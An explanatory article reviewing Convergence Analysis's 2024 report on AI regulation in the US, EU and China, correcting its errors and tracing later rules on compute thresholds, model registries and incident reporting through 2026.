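# Convergence Analysis's "2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape"

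## What is the report, how was it made, and who has used it?

*2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* is a 75-page policy report by Deric Cheng and Elliot McKernon, which the nonprofit Convergence Analysis published in May 2024. They compare the rules on artificial intelligence in the United States, the European Union and China, one topic at a time, from government databases of AI models to the labelling of AI-generated images. China issued its measures on generative AI in July 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October (the 2023 Executive Order), and the EU was finishing its AI Act while Cheng and McKernon wrote. They wrote the report for policymakers, researchers and newcomers who wanted an overview without reading hundreds of pages of law.

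Convergence Analysis grew out of a collaboration that David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain ran from 2017 to 2021 on existential-risk strategy, the study of how to avoid human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. When it launched as a think tank of ten people in March 2024, it announced the landscape report as one of its first outputs. Convergence said the report was needed because policymakers and chief executives had to work through dozens of scattered resources over many weeks to reach an informed position on AI policy, and came away with different vocabularies and priorities. The organisation budgeted $950,000 for 2024, according to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, and its money comes from philanthropists and grant-makers worried about existential risk. That interest probably shaped the choice of topics, which includes a chapter on weapons of mass destruction but none on copyright.

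Cheng led governance research at Convergence and had worked in software engineering at Google and the blockchain company Alchemy. McKernon has a doctorate in mathematics and had worked as a technical and science writer. Neither biography mentions legal training, which matters where a passage depends on the wording of a statute. Four colleagues edited the text. Three outside reviewers, Ben Harack, Melissa Hopkins and Sean McGregor, read it mainly for incident reporting and weapons hazards, so the other seven chapters probably had less outside checking.

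### From forum posts to a report

Cheng and McKernon published the report as a series of posts before compiling it. On 11 March 2024 they posted the first, *AI Incident Reporting*, a review of incident-reporting rules, on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who work on AI safety. In it they said they planned about ten posts, followed by a compilation, and asked readers to point out errors and omissions. Eight more posts appeared by 10 May, and the compiled report appeared on 28 May. The dates below come from McKernon's list of posts on LessWrong.

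| Chapter | Pages | What it covers | First posted (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of AI regulations | 7–16 | How governments classify AI and organise enforcement | 7 May |
| Evaluation and risk assessment | 17–26 | Tests of what a model can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm | 19 March |
| Model registries | 27–31 | Government databases in which developers must enter their models or algorithms | 22 March |
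| Incident reporting | 32–37 | Telling an authority or a shared database about harm, or near harm, from AI | 11 March |
| Open-source models | 38–45 | Models that developers release for others to download and modify | 29 April |
| Cybersecurity of frontier models | 46–53 | Protection of the most capable models, and of user data, against theft and leaks | 25 April |
| Discrimination requirements | 54–59 | Bias in hiring, credit, public benefits and similar decisions | 4 April |
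| Disclosures | 60–66 | Labels, watermarks and information about training data | 29 March |
| CBRN hazards | 67–74 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | 10 May |

Most of the chapters follow one pattern. They begin with background, under headings phrased as questions, and often cite a precedent from another industry. The chapter on model registries, for example, uses drug registration, and the one on AI incidents uses US aviation's confidential reporting scheme. The chapters then summarize the American, European and Chinese regulatory texts, usually article by article. In the last part, "Convergence's Analysis", Cheng and McKernon argue for their own views, with headline claims about gaps in the law and what they expected over the next one to five years, and a few supporting points under each. The chapter on structure has a list of each government's "key traits" instead.

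The report was compiled quickly, which left editing errors. In the open-source chapter, the survey of current law appears under a heading about incident reporting, and a sentence on compliance with labelling rules breaks off in the middle. Some revisions also made claims firmer without new evidence. In March, Cheng and McKernon wrote that China "appears to be set on developing" a government incident database. In May, they wrote that China "is developing" one, based on the same draft measures from December 2023.

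### Scope and method

Cheng and McKernon chose their three governments because these were the most influential and had jurisdiction over nearly all leading AI labs and infrastructure. That is a reasonable choice for a survey concerned with the most capable models. It leaves out Canada and Brazil, which both had AI bills under discussion. The report surveys the United Kingdom, home of Google DeepMind, separately only in the evaluations chapter. For the US, it covers the federal government but not state law.

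Cheng and McKernon based the report on legal texts (the Chinese ones in English translation) and on commentary by think tanks, law firms, journalists and forum writers. The report contains no interviews with regulators or companies and no enforcement data of its own. They also did not code the texts, which would have meant answering the same fixed questions for each law. One result is that the report is inconsistent about which American measures are binding. They describe export controls on chips as the only binding measure in the chapter on structure, but write in the chapter on registries that the 2023 Executive Order has created rules that require developers to register certain models. Coding each measure as binding or not would have forced them to settle the point.

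Reading the law also can't fully show what it requires when it refers to documents that are not public. Chinese developers who register an algorithm must submit a security self-assessment, and Cheng and McKernon admit that they could not find out what it must contain. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar complaint about the whole field, arguing that researchers count "governance inputs" but hardly measure outcomes, such as how fast regulators investigate, how often they enforce, or whether they have enough staff. In fairness to Cheng and McKernon, who call their own analyses "lightweight", there was little to measure in May 2024 under an EU law that had not yet taken effect.

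### Terms

Training compute is the total amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model, however long the training takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a computer or cluster.

The 2023 Executive Order used both measures. It set compute thresholds above which developers had to report on a model: 10²⁶ FLOP of training in general, or 10²³ FLOP if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters had to report those with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold for models in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Cheng and McKernon give the 10²⁶ and 10²⁰ figures correctly in the registry chapter but swap their units in the cybersecurity chapter,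 which gives the model threshold as a speed.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The nearest term in the 2023 Executive Order is "dual-use foundation model". The EU AI Act has a broader category, "general-purpose AI model", for models that can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Many models that count as general-purpose under EU law are far less capable than frontier models, so Cheng and McKernon oversimplify when they treat the three terms as synonyms at the start of their cybersecurity chapter. The Act separately classifies an AI system as high-risk if people use it where it could seriously harm health, safety or rights, for instance in hiring or credit.

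An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Its developer may still keep the code and training data private, as Meta did with Llama 2, so an open-weight model is not necessarily fully open-source.

### Old article numbers in the EU AI Act

The report's references to the AI Act often point to the wrong articles in the official text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Cheng and McKernon took most of their article numbers from an earlier version, in which late additions still carried letters. The official text renumbered the articles, so many of the old numbers now refer to different provisions. Article 52, which Cheng and McKernon cite for transparency duties, now sets out how developers notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Article 60 now covers testing in real-world conditions, and Article 62 covers help for small companies.

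| Number in the report | Subject | Final number |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(5g) | Exemption for open-source AI systems | Article 2(12) |
| Article 52 | Transparency towards users; labelling of AI-generated content | Article 50 |
| Article 52a | When a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk | Article 51 |
| Article 52b | Notification of the Commission | Article 52 |
| Article 52c | Duties for all general-purpose models | Article 53 |
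| Article 52d | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Article 55 |
| Article 60 | EU database of high-risk systems | Article 71 |
| Article 62 | Reporting of serious incidents | Article 73 |
| Article 65 | National procedure for AI systems that present a risk | Article 79 |
| Article 68j | Power to evaluate general-purpose models | Article 92 |
| "Article (60m)", in fact a recital | Systemic risks, including CBRN | Recital 110 |

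Article 15, on the accuracy and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, was not renumbered. One reference, in the evaluations chapter, comes from an even older draft. It places general-purpose AI in Article 4b, as in the version that EU governments agreed on in late 2022. The final Act covers general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56.

In the same chapter, Cheng and McKernon call the law "the EU's draft AI Act". The European Parliament passed it on 13 March 2024, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted it on 21 May, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Passed AI Act including monitoring requirements for high-risk AI systems*. The report came out a week later. The word "draft" is most likely left over from an earlier version of the chapter. Elsewhere they describe the Act as "formally adopted in March 2024", which is two months too early if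 adoption is dated from the Council's vote.

### Readers, citations and the registry proposal

Convergence Analysis reported in March 2025 that the landscape report was the most read of its 2024 publications, without giving a figure, and that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had built it into its AI governance curriculum. The report suits that use because Cheng and McKernon recommend reading it one topic at a time rather than in one sitting, and BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) is for people who need an introduction to standards, regulation and foreign policy on AI.

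Public discussion was sparse. On LessWrong the report received 30 points and no comments, and the nine posts before it received two comments in total. Convergence Analysis's summary on the EA Forum received one short compliment, from a reader who had not finished the report, and the only comment on the incident-reporting post was an automatic summary from the forum's staff. *The Manhattan Trap*, the organisation's January 2025 paper against a race to superintelligence, received 86 points and eleven comments, according to LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)*. Reference works tend to attract less argument than papers that defend a thesis, but the request for corrections also brought little visible response, which is not evidence that the text is accurate.

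The report's clearest effect was on Convergence's next project, because working on it persuaded the organisation that model registration was a neglected subject. In autumn 2024, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed in *AI Model Registries* that national governments set up registries of frontier models. Cheng was again an author, as was Gillian Hadfield. Developers would register a model before deploying it and review the entry twice a year. They would disclose details including its size, training compute, data, architecture, hardware, security measures and evaluation results. The threshold for inclusion would exclude the models of the day but include the next generation. Registration would involve no licence and no mandatory safety standard. For enforcement, McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on customers, who would have to check that any frontier model they use is registered,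 and secondly on fines set as a percentage of the developer's turnover. Governments would run the registries themselves and keep sensitive entries confidential. *AI Model Registries* cites the landscape report as evidence that existing American, European and Chinese oversight was limited and still developing.

According to Convergence Analysis's own review, this second report then contributed to a consultation with the US Bureau of Industry and Security on reporting rules, and some of its language went into the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If that account is right, the landscape report had some indirect influence on policy.

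Few outsiders have cited the report, and the clearest citation is in the registry proposal. Cheng and McKernon planned to "continually update" the report and, knowing that it would age, sent readers to the Convergence website for newer versions. But McKernon's list of posts, which runs to February 2025, includes no second edition, and Convergence turned to the economics of advanced AI, international security and public awareness in its published plans for 2025.

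### Was it the first of its kind?

Convergence Analysis called the report "first-of-its-kind" when announcing it. In the report itself, the organization wrote more cautiously that it knew of no published work that compared these laws in detail or broke them down by topic.

Cheng and McKernon were not the first to compare AI regulation across governments. Sentinella (2024), in *Tracking evolving policy paradigms in a hallmark year for AI governance*, mentions that the International Association of Privacy Professionals updated its global tracker of AI law in February 2024. Academic comparisons of the American, European and Chinese approaches go back at least to 2022. Other work covered single topics. In March 2024, the month of the first forum post, Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, studied incident reporting for Georgetown University's Center for Security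 and Emerging Technology (CSET). The CSET brief reviews legislative initiatives worldwide and picks out Brazil and Canada alongside China and the EU. Cheng and McKernon's combination of nine topics, three governments and legal references down to the article, in one free document, may well have been new in May 2024.

Similar reports soon followed. In October, *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) compared the same three powers. It also covered the American states, which Cheng and McKernon had left out, with a focus on California's Senate Bill 1047. The following April, Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2024* (2025) compared countries, made predictions for the coming year, and also covered companies and multilateral groups.

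*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (May 2025) argues that a detailed description of each law is only a snapshot, and that regulation changes so fast that any static survey is soon obsolete. Its opening example is the 2023 Executive Order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper proposes a taxonomy with a fixed set of eleven categories for classifying any AI law, old or new. The categories include whether a law is in force, whom it applies to, what sanctions it carries, and whether it targets a technology or its applications. The researchers interviewed regulators and independent experts, coded each text against the categories, and revised the categories as they went. They included only binding instruments, reasoning that people who mistake voluntary guidelines for law will think they are safer than they are. The related-work section covers trackers, legal comparisons and conceptual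 frameworks, but does not include the Convergence report.

The criticism of static surveys is right, as the fate of the promised updates shows, but the taxonomy also goes out of date. Its five test cases include the American order, which had already been revoked when the paper appeared, and Canada's AI and Data Act, a bill that had lapsed in January 2025. The taxonomy's categories remain useful even when the entries under them become outdated. Cheng and McKernon's opening chapter also has some lasting categories, such as horizontal regulation (one law for all uses of AI) and vertical regulation (separate rules for particular uses or technologies). A taxonomy also serves a different purpose from a survey. It can record that a law has sanctions and a regulator, but a developer who wants to know what to report after an accident, and to whom, still needs someone to read the relevant article of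 the law.

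## How does the report say the US, the EU and China differ?

Cheng and McKernon explain the differences mainly by what each government wants. They say China regulates AI to control what people see and publish, the EU to protect its citizens' rights, and the United States to stay ahead of China. Before profiling the three governments, they set out the choices any government faces when it writes rules for AI, which still make a useful checklist. The profiles need more correction, especially the American one, because the executive order it centres on lasted less than fifteen months.

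### Four ways to classify AI

A government first has to decide which systems a rule covers. The most familiar way is to sort them by application, so that health-privacy law covers a hospital's software and anti-discrimination law covers a program that filters CVs. Regulators can then build on existing law. But a new use may not fit any existing category, and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can be used in many fields. Cheng and McKernon say this is why EU legislators added separate provisions for general-purpose models in 2022.

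Sorting models by training compute avoids the problem, because the regulator does not need to know what a model is for. The reasoning is that capability rises with compute, so the models trained with the most compute are the most likely to cause harm. Cheng and McKernon admit that compute is only a rough measure of capability, since better algorithms and data also make models more capable.

Regulators who classify AI systems by risk must still decide how to measure it. Cheng and McKernon give three methods: testing models for dangerous capabilities, as the AI company Anthropic proposed in its Responsible Scaling Policy; listing dangerous uses, as the EU does; and setting a compute threshold, as the 2023 Executive Order did. The last two amount to classifying by application and by compute, though they do say that the approaches overlap. Still, a reader learns little from the label "risk-based"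 without knowing what the regulator measures.

China treats AI models as one kind of algorithm, alongside recommendation feeds and translation tools, so it can include AI in its wider rules for digital technology. Because its definition of an algorithm is so broad, a company often has to file separate, detailed reports on several algorithms.

### Where rules apply and who enforces them

Cheng and McKernon use "point of regulation" for the place in the supply chain where a government applies its rules. American companies held 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government could restrict Chinese developers through export controls while leaving models such as ChatGPT almost free of binding rules. The EU applies its rules to the organisations that put AI on its market.

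*2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* says the US found export controls effective, but controls on chips work only if officials can track the chips. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion.

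Two further choices concern the number of enforcers and the breadth of the rules.

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One central agency | Pools expertise, money and jurisdiction | May lack knowledge of particular fields; AI companies may come to steer it |
| Several agencies | Each can fit enforcement to its own field | Agencies may be stretched thin, and new problems such as deepfakes may belong to none of them |
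| Horizontal law | One comprehensive set of requirements, which simplifies compliance | May reach too far before legislators understand the technology |
| Vertical rules | Precise, and easier to put into practice | May miss systems that span several fields, or conflict with one another |

These trade-offs are plausible, but Cheng and McKernon offer little evidence for them. Their main example of the problems with having several agencies is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which applied its old definition of a security to cryptocurrencies. They consider the results disastrous for innovation, but a single central agency could also make the mistake of stretching old definitions to cover new technology.

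### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of three sets of rules, each for one kind of technology:

- The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions cover personalised rankings, search filters and similar systems, and created the national algorithm registry. Cheng and McKernon date them to August 2021, when the CAC published a draft. The final version took effect in March 2022.
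- The Deep Synthesis Provisions of November 2022 cover algorithms that generate text, voices, images or video. The CAC wrote them to combat deepfakes.
- The Interim Generative AI Measures of July 2023 respond to ChatGPT and extend the earlier rules to large language models, with stricter requirements on training data.

Cheng and McKernon call this approach vertical and iterative, and note that the rules are vaguely worded. Article 5 of the generative AI measures, for example, encourages content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting". Such language leaves the CAC free to interpret the rules as it likes. In the forum version of the chapter, Convergence Analysis said the broad requirements allowed "arbitrary enforcement", which the compiled report softens to "broad and perhaps arbitrary enforcement". The evidence that the rules aim at social control is that all three sets refer to "Core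 Socialist Values", and the deep synthesis rules also require the correct political direction.

The wording supports that reading, but the profile leaves out provisions with a different purpose. The recommendation rules let users switch off personalised recommendations (Article 17), protect the pay and rest of workers managed by an algorithm (Article 20), and forbid unreasonable price discrimination between consumers (Article 21). Article 20 is evidence against Cheng and McKernon's claim that China seemed to have given employment low priority.

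Convergence Analysis also expected China to publish a comprehensive AI law in late 2024 or after. A June 2023 legislative plan had proposed one, and the report cited the precedent of internet regulation, which China introduced piece by piece in the 2000s before passing a general Cybersecurity Law. No comprehensive AI law appeared in 2024 or 2025. Instead, in October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding a short article on AI that took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and monitoring risks more closely. The report's description of China's method was therefore more accurate than the forecast based on it.

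### The European Union

The EU put almost all its AI rules into one law, the AI Act, which sorts systems into four tiers of risk. It bans systems with unacceptable risk, such as those that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. High-risk systems, which include many of those used in critical infrastructure, education and employment, need risk assessments, good data, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, and minimal-risk systems face almost no requirements. General-purpose models have separate requirements, and a system built on one can also count as high-risk, depending on its use.

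Cheng and McKernon infer that the EU aims to protect rights. Their evidence is the list of high-risk uses, which includes schooling, jobs, migration and the courts, along with the ban on social scoring and the right of any citizen to complain to an authority. This is the most convincing of their three accounts of motive because it draws on the operative rules and not only on statements of principle.

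"2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape" is less accurate on how the EU AI Act is enforced. It says that a "centralized body", the European AI Office, implements the Act, but the Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. The report's own evaluations chapter describes national authorities investigating dangerous systems and ordering corrections. The Act is thus a horizontal law with largely decentralised enforcement. The report's framework makes this combination easy to miss because it treats the scope of a law and the centralisation of its enforcement as nearly the same question.

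The report's figures for fines are also out of date. Cheng and McKernon give a range of 1.5% to 7% of worldwide turnover, or a fixed sum in millions of euros if that is greater. Under Article 99 of the final Act, the lowest of the three maximum rates is 1%, and the cap for small and medium-sized companies is the percentage or the fixed sum, whichever is lower.

Article 113 of the EU AI Act staggers the dates on which its duties begin. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans applied from 2 February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Most other provisions, including those on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses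 such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The consolidated text of the Act gives the current dates.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

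### The United States

With Congress deadlocked, the report describes US AI policy mainly through three executive actions. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security banned exports of advanced chips, chip-making equipment and related expertise to China. The same month the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out five non-binding principles on matters such as privacy and discrimination. The 2023 Executive Order on AI gave tasks to many federal agencies. Cheng and McKernon call the US approach decentralised and largely non-binding, and note that a president cannot give agencies extra money for the work.

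"2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape" concludes that rivalry with China drives American policy, because the only binding US measures were the export controls. That conclusion depends on ignoring the non-binding documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is about citizens' rights, and parts of the 2023 Executive Order deal with discrimination in hiring and public benefits.

The premise that the Order's reporting duties did not bind developers is also wrong. They were binding because Section 4.2 of the Order (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023) invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president place requirements on industry for national defence. The report's registry chapter implies that the duties were binding, but its opening chapter denies it.

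The US has since moved away from an export policy meant only to slow China down. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government.

### Compute thresholds

The 2023 Executive Order set a general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a lower one of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its reporting rule for computing clusters of 10²⁰ FLOP/s covered only those with internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

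A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take just under 17 minutes to reach the biological threshold and 11.6 days to reach the general one. Real training takes longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum the whole time.

The unit error in the report's cybersecurity chapter matters because a machine that performed 10²⁶ operations per second would be a million times faster than the cluster that the Order required owners to report. The opening chapter makes a milder version of the same mistake when it says that the Order measured training in FLOP/s.

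The report also omits the EU's main compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Cheng and McKernon list the two grounds for the classification, a technical assessment or a decision by the Commission, but leave out this presumption. Elsewhere they mention only "certain thresholds". The report does include the figure 10²⁵, but as an estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

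This weakens Cheng and McKernon's description of compute as the distinctively American approach. The EU's threshold was ten times lower than the American one and close to the estimated compute of a model already on the market, whereas they say no existing model reached the American threshold. The EU's threshold also has greater consequences, since providers of models above it have continuing duties backed by fines. The two thresholds do work differently. The American one determined whether a developer had to report, while exceeding the European one creates a presumption that the provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

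In July 2025 the Commission added a lower figure in its guidelines on the Act. Under these guidelines, training compute above 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, is an indication that a model is general-purpose.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Time at 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Executive Order, general | 10²⁶ | 11.6 days | Ended January 2025 |
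| 2023 Executive Order, biological data | 10²³ | 17 minutes | Ended January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 28 hours | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 17 minutes | Guidance since July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 11.6 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 11.6 days | Takes effect January 2027 |

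The two state laws use the old federal figure of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Cheng and McKernon could have anticipated this if they had covered the states, because California's Senate Bill 1047, which was before the legislature in May 2024, already used the same figure. The governor vetoed that bill. The bills that followed kept the figure but, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

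The Takshashila Institution predicted that compute thresholds would lose their relevance during 2025, because smaller models were becoming more efficient and developers were using more compute to run models after training. The prediction was wrong about the law, but the argument behind it is sound, and a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 can be far more capable than GPT-4 was.

### American rules since January 2025

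Five months before the US election, Cheng and McKernon warned that a new president could easily reverse an executive order. Donald Trump revoked the 2023 Executive Order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, confirms the revocation.

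The US has continued to govern AI by executive order. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that an earlier outline suggested 90 days and that the order explicitly rules out licensing. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) still treats the order as a sharp change of course for an administration that began by cancelling its predecessor's rules.

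On 29 September the White House followed with an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Cheng and McKernon described American policy in 2024 as a "largely non-binding approach relying on executive action", and that description also fits 2026, under a president of the other party.

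The practice may be stricter than the documents. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

Congress has been slow to pass AI laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One dispute is over whether federal law should override state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state rules on frontier models. The original FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in July, would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

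By 4 December that had changed. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
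- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

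In the report's terms, any of these bills would give the US a central enforcer and shift its regulation from chips towards models. That would make the US more like the EU than Cheng and McKernon found it to be in 2024. But any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

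## What does it find on model registries, incident reporting and safety evaluations?

To enforce these rules, officials need to know which AI systems exist and what they do. A government can make developers register their systems, report accidents or carry out tests, and Cheng and McKernon give each tool a chapter. Their forecast for incident reporting has mostly come true. Outside China, registries have mattered less than they expected. They also argued that lawmakers could not yet require safety tests, but they overlooked a duty to test in the AI Act, which the European Parliament had already passed.

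### Model registries

China has the oldest registry. Under the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, a company that launches an algorithm able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must file it within ten working days (the report says ten days). The company submits its name, the algorithm's field of use and a security self-assessment. The CAC's two later sets of rules extended the filing requirement to deepfake tools and large language models.

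EU providers must register high-risk systems in a Commission database before putting them on the market. Cheng and McKernon think the database will serve mainly as a contact directory. This understates its role, because under the current law (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 71*) most entries will be public, and public authorities must also register the high-risk systems they use.

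The 2023 Executive Order did not create a registry in this sense, although the report calls its rules "registration". Developers of models above the compute thresholds had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until official testing guidelines existed, those results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports, but had not issued a final rule when the Order ended.

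| | China's algorithm registry | EU database | 2023 Executive Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Algorithms that can influence opinion or mobilise people, including generative AI | High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act | Models and computing clusters above set thresholds |
| Time of filing | Within ten working days of launch | Before sale or use | From the planning of training onwards |
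| Public access | Partial | Mostly open | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In use | Expected in the second half of 2027 | Ended January 2025 |

Cheng and McKernon argue that a government's choice of what to register is "a clear indicator" of its priorities. China is the best example, since the CAC began with the algorithms that decide what people see. The EU evidence is more mixed. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as high-risk uses, which supports the view that the EU is protecting rights, but it also lists robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport. The EU database leaves out AI in regulated products such as surgical robots, but product regulators already keep their own records, so the omission need not mean the EU cares less about surgery. Providers of AI for police and border control must register in a section closed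 to the public, although these systems can do some of the most serious harm to rights.

Cheng and McKernon say that the US Order selected models by "raw performance metrics". This is wrong, because the Order used training compute, which doesn't measure performance. The contents of the reports it required are better evidence of American priorities than the compute threshold, and they support Cheng and McKernon's view that the government worried about theft and misuse of frontier models.

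The chapter's main forecast was that governments would build further rules on model registries, as the US Food and Drug Administration did with drug registries. Convergence Analysis expected governments to use the registries to require safety tests before release, link incident reports to particular models and disable risky models. China has come closest to this, though the CAC had already extended its registry twice before the forecast.

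In the EU, other duties are starting before the registry exists. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports that the Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements but did not change the separate article on registration. Companies may therefore have been required since 2 August 2026 to register in a database that does not exist.

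The Commission also tried to drop the registration requirement for systems in high-risk fields that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that legislators kept the requirement but simplified the information required. Without those entries, enforcement officials would have no list of the companies that had exempted themselves.

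American states have passed rules for frontier models without first building a model registry. New York has opened registration under its RAISE Act, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*, but it registers large frontier developers rather than models. Registering developers is enough for a regulator to know whom to contact, and it avoids deciding when a modified model needs a new entry.

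### Incident reporting

Cheng and McKernon describe two American systems as possible models for AI incident reporting. The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets anyone send a confidential report of a near miss or unsafe practice to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Workers who report usually receive limited immunity, and the programme publishes non-binding safety notices based on the reports. It supplements the compulsory reporting of accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. In the second system, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to report serious injuries and deaths. The agency investigates and can impose heavy fines.

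The chapter links the aviation reporting system to a drastic fall in deaths and OSHA to a 4% fall in injuries. This is weak evidence for preferring confidential reporting. The aviation claim relies on a document from the reporting programme itself, and flying also became safer for many other reasons. The OSHA figure comes from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre.

AI had neither kind of system in 2024. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, relied on volunteers who submitted cases from news articles and other public sources. Its founder, Sean McGregor, was one of the report's outside reviewers.

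#### The European Union

Cheng and McKernon wrongly say that developers must report serious incidents to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Under the final text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The Supervisor has that role only for AI used by the EU's own institutions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, since the 2026 amendments, providers report to the AI Office instead if it alone supervises them, for example when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

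A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that any one of these is enough to require a report, but warns that the threshold will be hard to apply uniformly. Providers have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if critical infrastructure fails or the infringement is widespread. They must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

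Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Article 55 sets the corresponding duty for general-purpose models, but only for those with systemic risk, whereas the report describes it as applying to all of them.

#### China

The report covers a December 2023 draft of the Chinese rules, which gave every operator one hour to report a severe incident. The final measures took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), they keep the one-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure but give other network operators four hours. Some triggers are stricter than in the draft. Operators of critical infrastructure must now report an overall outage of ten minutes, rather than 30, while the threshold for direct economic loss is still 5 million yuan, or about $700,000.

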